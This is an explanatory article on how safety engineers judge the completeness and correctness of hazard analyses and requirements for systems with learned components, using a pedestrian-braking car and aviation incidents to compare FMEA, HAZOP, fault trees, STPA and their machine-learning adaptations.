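# Completeness and correctness of safety analysis for machine-learning systems

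## What do "complete" and "correct" mean in a safety analysis?

In safety analysis, engineers work out how a machine could hurt someone, and what must be true of it to prevent that, before it goes into use. They have done this for decades with aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices, and now also do it with systems that have a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. The work mainly produces documents that list dangerous situations and their causes, and set requirements meant to keep those situations under control. Anyone who relies on these documents needs to know whether they leave out something that matters for safety (completeness) and whether their contents are true (correctness). Both are harder to establish than they look, partly because engineers in different fields apply the two words to different things.

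### A car that brakes for pedestrians

Suppose a car has a forward camera, a pedestrian detector trained on street images, and a link from the detector to the emergency brake. When the detector registers a person in the lane ahead, the car brakes without waiting for the driver. The example and its later numbers are invented, but the steps are those of an ordinary project.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its surroundings. Here the harm is an injury to a pedestrian, and the hazard is a car approaching a person with the brake still off. If the driver looks up in time or the person jumps back, the hazard passes without injury. Designers can't control how pedestrians react, so they work on the hazard.

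*Hazard analysis* is the systematic search for hazards, their causes and possible controls. HAZOP, FMEA and STPA are three published procedures for doing this. Some causes are breakages, such as a loose camera cable. Others are *triggering conditions*, circumstances in the surroundings that set off hazardous behaviour even though every part is working. For example, low sun behind the pedestrian can wash out the image, so the detector misses them.

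For each hazard, the team writes at least one *safety requirement*, a statement of what the system or a part of it must do, or never do, to keep the hazard under control. "The car must not hit a pedestrian standing in its lane" is a safety requirement on the whole car. From it the team derives requirements on the camera, the detector and the brakes. A component's *specification* is the set of requirements that people build and test it against. The team must also state the *operational design domain* (ODD), the road types, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. The team then runs tests on recorded images and on a track with dummies.

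The risk that remains after all of these measures is the *residual risk*. To argue that this risk is small enough, the team writes a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A reviewer might object that every dummy on the track was the size of an adult. This objection is a *defeater*, a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in the safety case.

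The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the bodies that advise the US government on science and engineering, sets out much the same sequence in eight steps, from hazard analysis through to certification. The order matters because an early omission carries over into later steps. If nobody lists a hazard, nobody writes a requirement for it, and so nobody designs a control or a test, which leaves the hazard in place even if the later steps are done perfectly.

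### Validation and verification

In civil aviation, the guideline ARP4754 defines *validation* as showing that requirements are correct and complete. The standards body SAE International wrote this guideline for developing aircraft and their systems in 1996, at the request of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Revision A, the *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010), has separate sections on correctness checks and completeness checks. The completeness section covers templates, checklists and the involvement of users, operators and maintainers. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* dates revision B to December 2023.

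In *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, a study for the FAA, Boeing engineers DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016) describe a correct requirement as one that engineers can verify and that agrees with the other requirements. Requirements are complete when they address the interests of everyone concerned: operators, maintainers, regulators and end customers. On this reading, correctness depends largely on how the requirements are worded and fit together, while completeness depends on what these groups need.

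A requirement can be testable and consistent but still factually wrong. DeSalvo and Fogarty describe a requirement that set the time for a handshake between two aircraft systems, in which each system signals to the other that it is ready. Experts reviewed the figure and believed it, but testing showed that the time was too long.

*Verification* takes the requirements as given and checks whether the system meets them. DO-254, the companion guideline for airborne electronic hardware, draws the same line between the two activities, in definitions that Siemens quotes. If a control law calls for a plus sign and someone implements a minus, the requirement was fine and the mistake is one for verification to catch. (DeSalvo and Fogarty use exactly this example.)

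But verification helps little when the requirements themselves are flawed. In *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems*, Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues (2020) surveyed aviation accidents and incidents in which a fault in one unit spread to the units connected to it. Typically, the units downstream of the error met their requirements and functioned as designed. Near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008, a faulty sensor unit on a Qantas A330 sent the flight-control system spikes of false data about the angle of the oncoming air. The aircraft pitched down abruptly, and 53 people went to hospital, 12 of them with serious injuries. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that this may count as a system-design error, since the flight-control system did not adequately check whether the incoming data were reasonable. They conclude that when every downstream unit has functioned as designed,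 either the account is missing a root cause or the requirements were incomplete, and the standards for verification do not apply.

### Assumptions, specification and requirement

In the 1990s, the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out a way to show that a specification is good enough, most fully in their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". They separate the *machine*, which the project will build, from the *environment*, the part of the real world that matters to the project. Jackson's "The meaning of requirements" (1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment. Zave goes further in a summary of the joint work, writing that the environment "is the only thing" where requirements are concerned. For example, people on the street care whether the car hits them, not what signal its detector outputs.

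A specification, in Jackson's definition, is a restricted form of requirement. It contains enough information for a programmer to build the machine without knowing anything further about the street. Something therefore has to bridge the gap between signals inside the car and people outside it, and that something is a set of assumptions about the domain. Write D for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The three must stand in this relation:

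D, S ⊢ R

In words: if the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, it follows that the requirement holds. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of course slides from the University of Waterloo, call this the Zave–Jackson validation formula. For the braking car it could look like this:

- R: at speeds up to 50 km/h, the car does not hit a pedestrian standing in its lane.
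- D: once the brake command arrives, the car loses at least 8 metres per second of speed every second. Also, a person standing in the lane is in the camera's view by the time the car is 20 m away.
- S: within 0.3 seconds of a person in the lane coming into view at 20 m, the detector sends the brake command, and it holds the command until the car stops.

R follows from school physics. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 m each second, so it travels 4.2 m during the 0.3 seconds before braking. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 13.9² / 16, or about 12.1 m. The car therefore stops after a little over 16 m, before it reaches the pedestrian 20 m away.

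There are three ways for this to go wrong while the detector does everything in its specification.

Suppose that the road is wet and the car slows by only 5 metres per second every second. It now needs about 23.5 m to stop, and it reaches the pedestrian at roughly 21 km/h. The reasoning from D and S to R is still valid, but D is false, so the derivation doesn't guarantee R on that road.

Or suppose that D is true but S allows the detector a full second instead of 0.3 seconds. S is then too weak to guarantee R, because the car rolls almost 14 m before it starts to brake, needs 26 m in all to stop, and hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h.

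The remaining fault is a missing R. The team should also have required that the car does not brake hard without cause. Nothing in the list above rules out braking when the lane is empty, so a detector that triggers hard braking for every shadow satisfies both S and R, even though it could cause a lorry to run into the back of the car.

These faults differ a lot in how people can find them. A reviewer can discover that S is too weak by derivation alone. To discover that D is false, someone has to know about wet roads or measure one. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping study of published research, likewise finds that validating requirements depends heavily on domain knowledge. A missing R is harder to find than either, because neither derivation nor measurement will reveal it unless someone first thinks to ask about it.

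All three are cases of what road-vehicle engineers call an *insufficiency of specification*, a gap or error in the specification that can lead to a hazard even if the system meets that specification.

Real aircraft have had such faults. DeSalvo and Fogarty describe pumps whose speed dipped after long power interruptions. The dips made the fluid level in a reservoir rise and fall quickly, and the quick fall triggered false alarms from the leak-detection logic. The designers had in effect assumed that a level falling that fast meant a leak, so D was false during a power interruption.

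Their best-known case is a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that took off from Perth on 1 August 2005. One of the accelerometers in its air-data unit had failed in June 2001, giving falsely high readings, and the unit had ignored it since. Four years later another accelerometer failed, and a latent software fault caused the unit to use the first one's readings again. As the aircraft climbed through 36,000 feet on autopilot, it pitched up and rose to 41,000 feet, its airspeed fell from 270 knots to 158, and the stall warning went off. The crew returned safely to Perth.

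DeSalvo and Fogarty classify this as an unspecified requirement, and give as another example a power-up process for which no one had stated which latches, counters and inputs the software must reset. The label "missing requirement" is slightly misleading, because the missing line was in S. Surely no one at the manufacturer would have disputed the R, that the aircraft must not fly on data from a sensor it knows to be broken. People who count missing requirements often mix gaps like this, which a careful derivation from R could expose, with cases in which no one ever thought of the R.

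### Complete relative to what?

Zave says that the framework makes it possible to determine exactly what it means to finish requirements engineering successfully. This is true in the sense that, given R and D, S either suffices or doesn't. But the relation provides no way to test whether the set of Rs is complete, which is usually what people worry about.

An analysis or a specification is *complete* in the absolute sense if it leaves out nothing that matters for safety. It has *relative completeness* if someone has examined every item in a stated model or list, even if the model or list itself leaves something out. Suppose the braking team draws up a table of four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five pedestrian postures, and works through all 60 combinations. Their *coverage*, the share of a defined set of conditions, combinations or hazards that someone has examined or tested,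 is 100 per cent. But if the five postures don't include sitting in a wheelchair, the analysis is not complete in the absolute sense.

The problem is general. Let H be the set of all real hazards, M the set of hazards in the model, and E the set the team has examined. By checking the model's entries one by one, the team can show that everything in M is also in E. To conclude that everything in H is in E, it also needs the premise that everything in H is in M, which is a claim about the world that checking entries cannot support. Settling that claim by comparison would require a full list of H, and a team that had one would not need the analysis. A single omission, such as the wheelchair, is enough to refute a claim of absolute completeness, while supporting evidence can only make the claim more plausible.

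Relative completeness is still worth having, and it takes a lot of skilled work. In *A Practical Approach for Aircraft Systems Requirements Validation in Compliance with ARP4754*, Turco, Zanetti and colleagues at Leonardo Helicopters describe how engineers validated the flight-control requirements of the AW609, a tiltrotor flown entirely through electronic controls. The engineers went function by function, because a reviewer who sees a whole function at once can more easily spot a missing, wrong or duplicated requirement. For each sub-function, they compared the requirements with an architecture diagram and filled in a checklist based on a template agreed with the certification authority. They tended to make less experienced people the "requirement originators", expecting them to ask more questions and be less biased by prior beliefs, and kept the veterans for the independent review. Using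 the checklist and diagram establishes completeness relative to them. The newcomers' questions are meant to find what the diagram omits, which is probably more valuable and certainly harder to measure.

Large projects also check completeness level by level. Carson and Noel (2018), in *Formalizing Requirements Verification and Validation*, express part of ARP4754A's "correct and complete" in logic. Engineers split a parent requirement into several child requirements. The children are *sufficient* if meeting all of them guarantees that the system meets the parent, and a child is *necessary* if the system cannot meet the parent without it. Carson and Noel score both properties as yes or no, and add that each requirement must be feasible and clear enough to verify. The top-level requirements have no parent, so engineers have to compare them with what stakeholders need. Logic can't prove that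 this comparison is complete, because stakeholders may forget some of their needs.

Evidence for the stronger claim could come from having several teams develop requirements independently. The National Academies suggest this, and treat good agreement among the teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. That seems right, although teams with the same training and textbooks may well agree because they share a blind spot. DeSalvo and Fogarty judge the industry's guidance on testing against requirements to be generally acceptable for highly integrated aircraft, but they find critical gaps in its guidance on identifying missing requirements. Boeing wrote its own procedure for tracing how one failure cascades through many systems, and this led to changes in design, software, wiring and crew procedures. The company does not believe it would have found the need for these changes by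 simply following ARP4754A and its companion on safety assessment. This is Boeing's account of its own method and should be discounted somewhat, but it is still testimony from an experienced manufacturer that the official procedure was not enough.

### Correct analysis, correct specification

"Correct" also has two meanings. An *analysis* is correct if its findings are true, meaning that the causes it lists lead to the hazards and the severities it assigns are right. A *specification* is correct if a system that met it would be safe in its real surroundings.

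An analysis can be correct when the specification isn't, and vice versa. The braking team might correctly find that wet roads lengthen stopping distances and that the resulting collisions are severe. If someone then leaves the 20 m in the specification because the camera can't manage more, the analysis is correct but the specification isn't. Or the team might blame the detector's misses on fog when the cause is low sun, yet still require reliable detection at 30 m in all conditions throughout the ODD. That specification could be adequate, but only by luck, and the false finding will cause trouble later, when someone relaxes the requirement for cars sold in places without fog.

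The damage from errors in severity is harder to see. In aviation, the severity of a function's failure sets its *development assurance level*. Turco and colleagues explain that this level determines how rigorously engineers must validate the function's requirements. If an analyst underrates a failure, it still appears on the list and every later step still happens, but with less care than the hazard deserves.

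### The same words in other vocabularies

This usage is not universal. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Verification and Validation* defines the two activities together, covering everything from whether the requirements are complete and correct to whether the finished system complies with them. NASA uses "validation" for checking that the finished product works as users expect in its intended environment. The University of York's guidance for robots and autonomous systems, *Validation of safety requirements*, is closer to the aviation sense because developers must demonstrate that the requirements are sufficient for safe behaviour within a defined operating environment.

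The sharpest contrast comes from within aviation, where an FAA workshop in December 2015 began work on the Overarching Properties, a proposal to base the approval of aircraft systems on three properties instead of long lists of objectives. *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA memorandum (Holloway, 2019), gives the agreed text. *Intent* reads: "The defined intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior." Desired behaviour means the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those that the safety assessment identifies. The defined intended behaviour is the record of them, typically a set of requirements. *Correctness* requires the implementation to be correct with respect to that record under foreseeable operating conditions. *Innocuity* means that any part of the implementation that the record does not require has no unacceptable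 impact. For example, if the supplier of the pedestrian detector had also trained it to read road signs, that ability would have to be harmless.

"Validation" in ARP4754 corresponds roughly to Intent, and "verification" is close to Correctness. Holloway points out that a product with errors in its requirements would lack Intent but might still have Correctness. To someone used to the older vocabulary, this sounds like saying that a system with incorrect requirements is correct. The working group foresaw this confusion and deliberately kept the words "requirements", "validation" and "verification" out of the three statements, because people tend to ignore the written definition of a word they think they already know. Holloway adds that the labels themselves have no meaning and could be replaced with arbitrary names, a point he and Daw repeat in a later paper on misconceptions about the proposal.

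The Overarching Properties are also unusually clear about what their completeness is relative to. Intent compares the record with what stakeholders have expressed. An applicant must state, but need not justify, the assumption that stakeholders know enough to express it. Foreseeable operating conditions cover "all known normal and abnormal conditions", which Holloway says makes an exception for conditions that developers and regulators do not know about. This is arguably fair for an approval decision, since a regulator can hardly hold a builder to conditions that nobody knew about. However, a product could possess all three properties and still contain a hazard unknown to everyone. Holloway warns against using the exception to dismiss conditions that merely seem very improbable, because history suggests that underestimating the range of feasible conditions is more dangerous than overestimating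 it.

### When a component is learned

Everything so far applies to a detector programmed by hand, and S is different when the detector is learned. In traditional design each component has a written functional specification. For a learned component, according to the National Academies, a set of training examples takes its place. The project's documents can still include the sentence about 0.3 seconds, but what the detector treats as a "person" depends on the images it learned from. No team can collect data for every possible combination of inputs, so a specification by examples "will always be incomplete", according to the National Academies. To get from the examples to R, engineers must assume that an input between training examples should get a response between theirs, which is a kind of smoothness. They must also assume that the training data vary in every important way that new cases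 will differ from old ones. If the people in the images vary in height and clothing but none of them sits in a wheelchair, that second assumption is false. It belongs to D, along with the grip of the tyres. A test driver can measure the grip, but the National Academies find that nobody can check the assumption about the data before the system is in use.

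## How do hazard analysis methods search for hazards, and what can each one miss?

A team has no full list of real hazards to check against, so it works through something it can list, such as the parts of the car or the commands that pass between them. Failure mode and effects analysis, the hazard and operability study, fault trees and STPA differ mainly in what the team lists, which largely determines the hazards it finds.

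### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with a list of parts. For each part, the team lists the ways it can fail, called failure modes. For each failure mode, the team then works out the effects on the rest of the system and notes the likely causes and any existing safeguards against them. In the braking car, a loose cable could stop the camera from sending images, or the camera could freeze and keep sending the same image. The brake could stick on or off.

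Teams often rank the rows by a *risk priority number*. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues) describes it as the product of three ratings, for severity, occurrence and detection. Suppose the ratings run from 1 to 10, and a high detection rating means that the failure is hard to notice. A missing image might score 9 × 4 × 1 = 36, because the computer detects it at once. A frozen image is rarer but looks normal, so it might score 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, and the team should deal with it first. The product can also mislead, because a nuisance rated 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 would outrank a potentially fatal failure rated 10 × 2 × 2 = 40.

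A finished FMEA is complete relative to the team's parts list and the failure modes listed for each part. The method works well for faults such as loose cables, but low sun is harder to capture because no part has failed. The team can add a row for "detector misses a person", but that row has to cover sun, fog, dark clothing, wheelchairs and everything else, and the procedure doesn't require the team to list them.

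Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on STPA, trace the weakness to studying parts one at a time. This approach is sound if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that analysts can examine in pairs. In one of their counterexamples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars parked on Washington state's ferries moved with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. The device had worked as its designers intended, so there would have been no failure for an FMEA of the device to list.

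### The hazard and operability study

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team lists deviations from the design intent instead of broken parts. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to the chemical industry of the 1970s and describes its steps. A group of specialists divides the system into *nodes*, each with its own function, and chooses attributes for each node, such as the flow through a pipe. The group pairs every attribute with a short list of *guide words*: no, more, less, as well as, part of, other than, early, late. Each pair describes a possible deviation. If a deviation could cause harm, the group looks for its causes and for ways to prevent or mitigate it.

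For example, the node could be the link from the pedestrian detector to the brake, and the attribute could be "detected person". "No" then means that the detector misses a person, "late" that it registers the person at 10 m instead of 20 m, and "other than" that it labels the person as a lamp post. "As well as" means that it detects an extra person who isn't there, which leads to hard braking in an empty lane. The braking team forgot the requirement to prevent this when it derived its specification, but working through the guide words brings it up mechanically.

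The team can also track its progress by counting cells. Six nodes with three attributes each and eight guide words make 144 cells, and a reviewer can see which are blank. So a HAZOP's completeness is relative to its nodes, attributes and guide words.

It also rests on the assumption, stated by Qi and colleagues, that a problem can arise only when something departs from the intended design. If the intent itself is wrong, there may be no deviation to find. Suppose the designers meant the detector to register people who stand or walk, and it does. Missing someone in a wheelchair is then not a deviation. A good team might well think of wheelchairs while discussing "no detected person", but the cell contains no list of the kinds of people there are. Guide-word catalogues written for computer vision, such as CV-HAZOP, are one attempt to supply such lists.

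### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, the team works backwards from a hazard to its causes. It writes the hazard at the top and, beneath it, the events that could directly cause it. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them when all are needed. The team repeats this for each event until it reaches *basic events*, which it doesn't break down further.

Suppose the designers of the braking car add a radar that can also trigger the brake. The hazard is still a car approaching a person with the brake off. There are five basic events:

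- B: the brake doesn't respond.
- P: the computer that handles both sensors fails.
- C: the camera delivers no usable image.
- N: the detector misses a person in a usable image.
- R: the radar misses the person.

The tree is then equivalent to B or P or ((C or N) and R). Multiplying this out gives the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the hazard, which are {B}, {P}, {C, R} and {N, R}. The two single-event sets show that the brake and the computer have no backup.

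Engineers often then attach probabilities to the events in a fault tree, and the results can be badly wrong. For {C, R} they would multiply the two probabilities, which is right only if the events are independent. Suppose heavy rain falls 1 per cent of the time, and each sensor fails in a tenth of encounters in heavy rain and never otherwise. Each sensor then fails once in 1,000 encounters, so multiplying gives one joint failure in a million. The true rate is one in 10,000, because both sensors fail in the same rain. Leveson and Thomas add that the calculation is valid only if failures follow some probability distribution, and that failures of software and people don't. They also give an example of how far a calculated figure can be from what happens. The maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries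 malfunctioned within two weeks.

An ordinary fault tree is complete relative to a causal model that exists mostly in the team's heads. If the team writes the model down formally, it can prove the tree complete relative to that model. A formal model defines the states the system can be in and the rules by which it moves between them, including what happens when a basic event occurs. Let H mean that the model has reached the hazard. The tree is complete if the following holds in every state the model can reach:

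H → B ∨ P ∨ (C ∧ R) ∨ (N ∧ R)

The formula above means that the hazard occurs only if every event in at least one cut set has occurred. Five events that either happen or don't, with no timing involved, give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which someone could check by hand. If the team had forgotten P, the formula would fail for the combination where only P is true, because the model reaches the hazard although every cut set on the shortened list is false. That combination identifies the missing cause. For models with timing and memory, a *model checker*, a program that explores every reachable state, can do the same check. This check tests the tree's completeness. The team can test its correctness by checking the reverse, that each cut set leads to the hazard in the model.

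The proof applies to a real street only to the extent that the model matches it. If the model assumes that a car always slows when its brake responds, it contains no state in which the car slides on ice, and the proof still succeeds. The model represents the detector only as N, an event that can happen at any moment. The team can therefore prove that a miss by the detector is dangerous when the radar also misses, but the proof doesn't show when the detector will miss. Replacing N with the trained network would require a formal definition of every image that shows a person. The team trained a detector because nobody has such a definition.

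### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as a loss of control instead of a chain of breakages. In the handbook's version the team takes four steps:

1. It lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. It draws a *control structure*, a diagram of the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
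3. It looks for *unsafe control actions*, commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context and in the worst surroundings.
4. It looks for *loss scenarios*, which explain how those unsafe commands could come about, or how a safe command could go wrong on its way to the brakes.

In the diagram for the braking car, an emergency-brake controller is above the car and its road. The controller sends the command "brake" down, and the detector's output and the wheel speed come back up. The driver is a second controller who can also brake.

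Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to "brake", they give:

- **The controller doesn't give the command.** A person is in the lane 20 m ahead, and no braking follows.
- **Giving the command causes the hazard.** The controller brakes hard in an empty lane with a lorry close behind. Wrong amounts and wrong directions belong here as well. In the handbook's own example, an aircraft's automatic brake, the entries include braking during take-off, braking too weakly after landing and braking unevenly so that the aircraft turns.
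- **The command comes too early, too late or out of order.** At 50 km/h the car needs about 12 m to stop once it begins to brake, so a command that comes when the person is 10 m away is too late.
- **The command stops too soon or lasts too long.** The controller releases the brake at 15 km/h because the person has bent down and dropped out of the detector's output. Or it holds the car on a level crossing after the person has gone.

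The team inverts each entry to get a requirement, for example "the controller must not command hard braking while the lane ahead is empty". The braking team skipped unwanted braking, which an analyst who works through all four types can't easily do.

The handbook requires the context in each entry to describe the real state of the world, rather than the controller's internal model of it. It also requires the team to list an unsafe command even if a safeguard exists, so the team can't leave out "no braking" on the grounds that the driver will probably react.

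Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". They reason that a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and that a command it does give can be wrong in itself, in when it starts or in how long it lasts. This seems right, but the categories cover only the kinds of unsafe command. Analysts still have to think of the contexts that make a command unsafe, such as the one with the lorry and the level crossing.

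STPA's completeness therefore depends on the control diagram and on the contexts the team considers for each command. Leveson and Thomas note that such a diagram doesn't normally capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire spreads. For example, it has no arrow for an overheated brake part melting the camera cable beside it. An FMEA might do better because it has a row for a broken cable.

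### Why the search for causes is less systematic

The categories make it fairly mechanical to find unsafe commands, but not to find their causes. Analysts following the handbook work backwards from the unsafe command. The controller may have broken down, its decision rule may be flawed, another controller may have sent it a bad command, or its internal model of the world may be wrong. If the model is wrong, analysts next examine the sensors, for which the handbook gives long lists of possible causes that tend to end in "other problems".

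In the aircraft example, the automatic brake fails to act on landing because it registers the aircraft as already stationary. This happens because the wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working. An analyst has to know something about anti-skid systems to write down this cause. The lists are a useful prompt, but they don't show the analyst what is missing.

Users noticed this. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes the complaint that the scenario process "feels ad-hoc" next to the table of unsafe commands, and sets out a more formal method. It amounts to a walk around the control loop. Suppose the car doesn't slow for a person in its lane:

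- If the brakes received the command, the fault is in how the car responded. Perhaps its tyres slid on ice.
- If the controller sent the command and the brakes never received it, the fault is in the path between them.
- If the controller sent nothing although its inputs correctly showed a person in the lane, the fault is in its decision.
- If its inputs didn't show the person, the fault is in the feedback, for example because low sun washed out the image.

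Each split is a yes-or-no question, so every case in this loop falls under one of the four headings. Combining the headings with the four kinds of unsafe command gives a table of 16 scenario patterns, where a reviewer can see any empty cell. For each pattern, the team looks for causes in which something broke and causes in which everything worked as specified.

Thomas illustrates the benefit with the Mars Polar Lander. As the lander's legs unfolded during descent, vibration produced a brief touchdown signal, and the software shut down the engines about 40 m above the surface. Every part worked as specified. In one of the 16 patterns, the software cuts the engines in mid-air while the touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is still flying. An analyst who has to write out that pattern will probably see the need for a rule against cutting the engines without an active landing signal.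 The software had no such rule, and according to Thomas, the safety assessment, which relied on methods such as fault trees and FMEA, had missed the omission.

The team can fill in a pattern by asking the engineers who know the system, which took less than 15 minutes on one real project. It can also use a general model of a controller that gives six places to look: the controller's responsibilities, its decision rules, its beliefs, how it interprets inputs, its current mode and any other inputs. When the team looks for the causes of a bad decision, it stops at the edge of the controller and covers the causes of bad inputs under feedback.

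Thomas lists 14 applications, from a nuclear one in 2016 to work with Google in 2024, and reports that each revealed critical scenarios that people had overlooked. These results are encouraging, but Thomas developed the method and took part in several of the projects. The results also cover only what the new method added, so we don't know what it missed. He concedes that the extra rules take longer to teach.

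He also suggests that the structure could allow mathematical proofs of scenario coverage. Such a proof would cover the patterns, but people would still have to answer "why would the controller decide this?" An engineer can answer that for a hand-written controller by reading the code, but nobody can give that kind of answer for a learned pedestrian detector. The search therefore can't continue past the network, whether the diagram shows the detector as a sensor or as part of the controller.

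### From unsafe commands to triggering conditions

One way around this is to list the outside circumstances that could make the network behave wrongly, without analysing its inside. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, tried this for a driverless car in a joint project with Volkswagen. They started from ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any breakdown, which suggests STPA as one way to identify triggering conditions.

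They chose a single hazard, a car getting too close to a pedestrian, and two kinds of behaviour that could produce it. Either the car fails to stop for someone in its lane, or it swerves out of its lane towards someone nearby. They derived 14 unsafe control actions from these and set aside two that involved remote human operators. The remaining 12 led to 103 loss scenarios. In one, the motion controller gives no brake command because the car estimates its own movement poorly.

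The team kept 55 of the 103 scenarios as relevant to its question. The causes it filtered out were mainly faults and breakdowns in control units and communication networks, which are covered by a different standard, ISO 26262. Their exclusion does not make the other 48 scenarios any less dangerous, so a project still has to make sure that someone addresses them.

Graubohm and colleagues then added a step to STPA. For each remaining scenario, they listed triggering conditions and the weakness that connected each condition to the scenario. For example, a car reacts too late to a person because low sun dazzles a sensor and the perception system isn't robust enough to cope. They used a sample of 18 conditions. Some of these applied to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible triggers. Where the standard proposes separate entries for rain, sleet, hail, fog, snowfall and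 more, the team used only rainfall, wet road, dirty road and dirty vehicle. The study shows that analysts can trace an unsafe command back to the weather, but it can't show that they found all the weather conditions that matter. The team leaves open how to adequately check the thoroughness of an STPA, and whether the method scales.

Graubohm and colleagues' criticisms of STPA may be more useful than their counts. They stress that STPA contributes little to finding hazards, because in its first step the team writes down hazards it already knows. They complain that published applications often suggest otherwise. The STPA handbook partly addresses this by advising teams to consider adding a hazard when an important unsafe command leads to none on the list. Graubohm and colleagues also find the list of vehicle behaviours extremely critical. If they had forgotten swerving, the analysis would also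 have missed every command and scenario that follows from it, and the remaining tables would have looked just as complete.

Other researchers had dismissed STPA's search for causes as haphazard brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues agree that the published instructions are too vague. But they argue, I think fairly, that the search is still directed, because it starts from a named hazard and works through named commands, and so depends less on one person's experience.

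### Adapting the search to learned components

Conditions outside the car can make a learned component go wrong, but so can its data, training or goals. Several groups have changed the older procedures to include these last three in the search.

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, start from the component's outputs. They sort hazardous outputs by whether they are accurate and by whether the component is performing as its developers expected from validation. This gives four *hazard contribution modes*:

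| | Accurate but hazardous | Hazardous with error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected performance** | A lane detector precisely locates old markings that roadworks have made obsolete, and the car follows them into the next lane. | Sensor errors make the lane edge seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts over it. |
| **Unexpected performance** | An unmanned aircraft has learned to bank left to avoid collisions, and does so head-on to a pilot who, following the rules of the air, banks right. | A detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background. |

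The scheme adds the "accurate" column, where an FMEA would have no failure to record. Smith and colleagues also distinguish the error that the requirement allows from the error at which the system becomes unsafe, two limits that are easy to confuse. If an output can be within the first limit but beyond the second, the specification is incorrect. They suggest handling the expected modes mainly through training data and objectives, and relying more on monitoring and backups during operation for the unexpected ones. They tried the scheme on short examples like those in the table and drafted a safety-case argument for one mode. They don't intend the list of modes to be complete.

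Qi and colleagues extend HAZOP with a method called HILLS, which applies guide words at three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the model, and the inside of the network. HILLS treats data collection and labelling as nodes. New guide words include "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). For the pedestrian detector, applying "incomplete" to "training images" adds a cell where an analyst might mention the wheelchair.

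The trial was a case study of an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. Qi and colleagues limited it to perception and defined 11 nodes. At the labelling node, for example, "wrong label" leads to low prediction accuracy, and the suggested remedy is to check the labels. Many entries are this general. An engineer can't learn from "low prediction accuracy" which objects the detector will miss or when, so the team still has to work out what the entry means for the vehicle. Linking the levels is also difficult. The proposed rule is to match identical guide words at two levels, and Qi and colleagues concede that this works only in the ideal case where analysts happen to choose the same words. They sketch a probabilistic network as an alternative, with purely illustrative numbers.

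At Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving lorries, Schmitt and colleagues apply FMEA to the training pipeline. Instead of a parts list, they use 11 steps, from requesting data through training and deployment to analysing feedback from the field. Their template already lists failure modes, causes and good practices. According to one entry, slow data collection can leave a model trained on data from the wrong season. For example, a pedestrian detector trained only on summer images might have no examples of people in winter coats before it is used on the road.

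The template looks useful as a checklist against forgotten steps, and safety assessors will recognise the format. But a completed row can still be wrong. For example, when the data given to the model lack useful measurements (inadequate feature engineering), the template recommends documenting all transformations. Good records would help someone trace the fault later, but they wouldn't supply the missing measurements. Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept to future work, so there is no evidence yet of what the template catches or misses on a real project.

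STPA is also difficult to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A single network may turn observations directly into actions, which leaves few separate controllers or commands to draw. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the mission into phases and looks for unsafe actions in each. It replaces much of the reasoning about causes with experiments that vary the wind, the obstacles or the sensor noise to find when the behaviour becomes unsafe. The results guide changes to the reward and the training.

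They tried this on a simulated delivery drone and report results for the phase in which it flies around an obstacle. The drone succeeded every time in still air and in a light breeze. Its success rate fell to 95 per cent at a wind speed of 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 and 40 per cent at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it was 90 per cent. These separate success rates are more informative than a single average score. The team used them to plan extra training in wind, but doesn't report whether the training helped.

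Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. This is hard to accept, because even in still air the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the 0.25 m minimum in their own safety constraint. They state that the method can't guarantee to identify every loss scenario. It covers only the phases and disturbances that someone chose to simulate, and its results depend on how faithful the simulator is.

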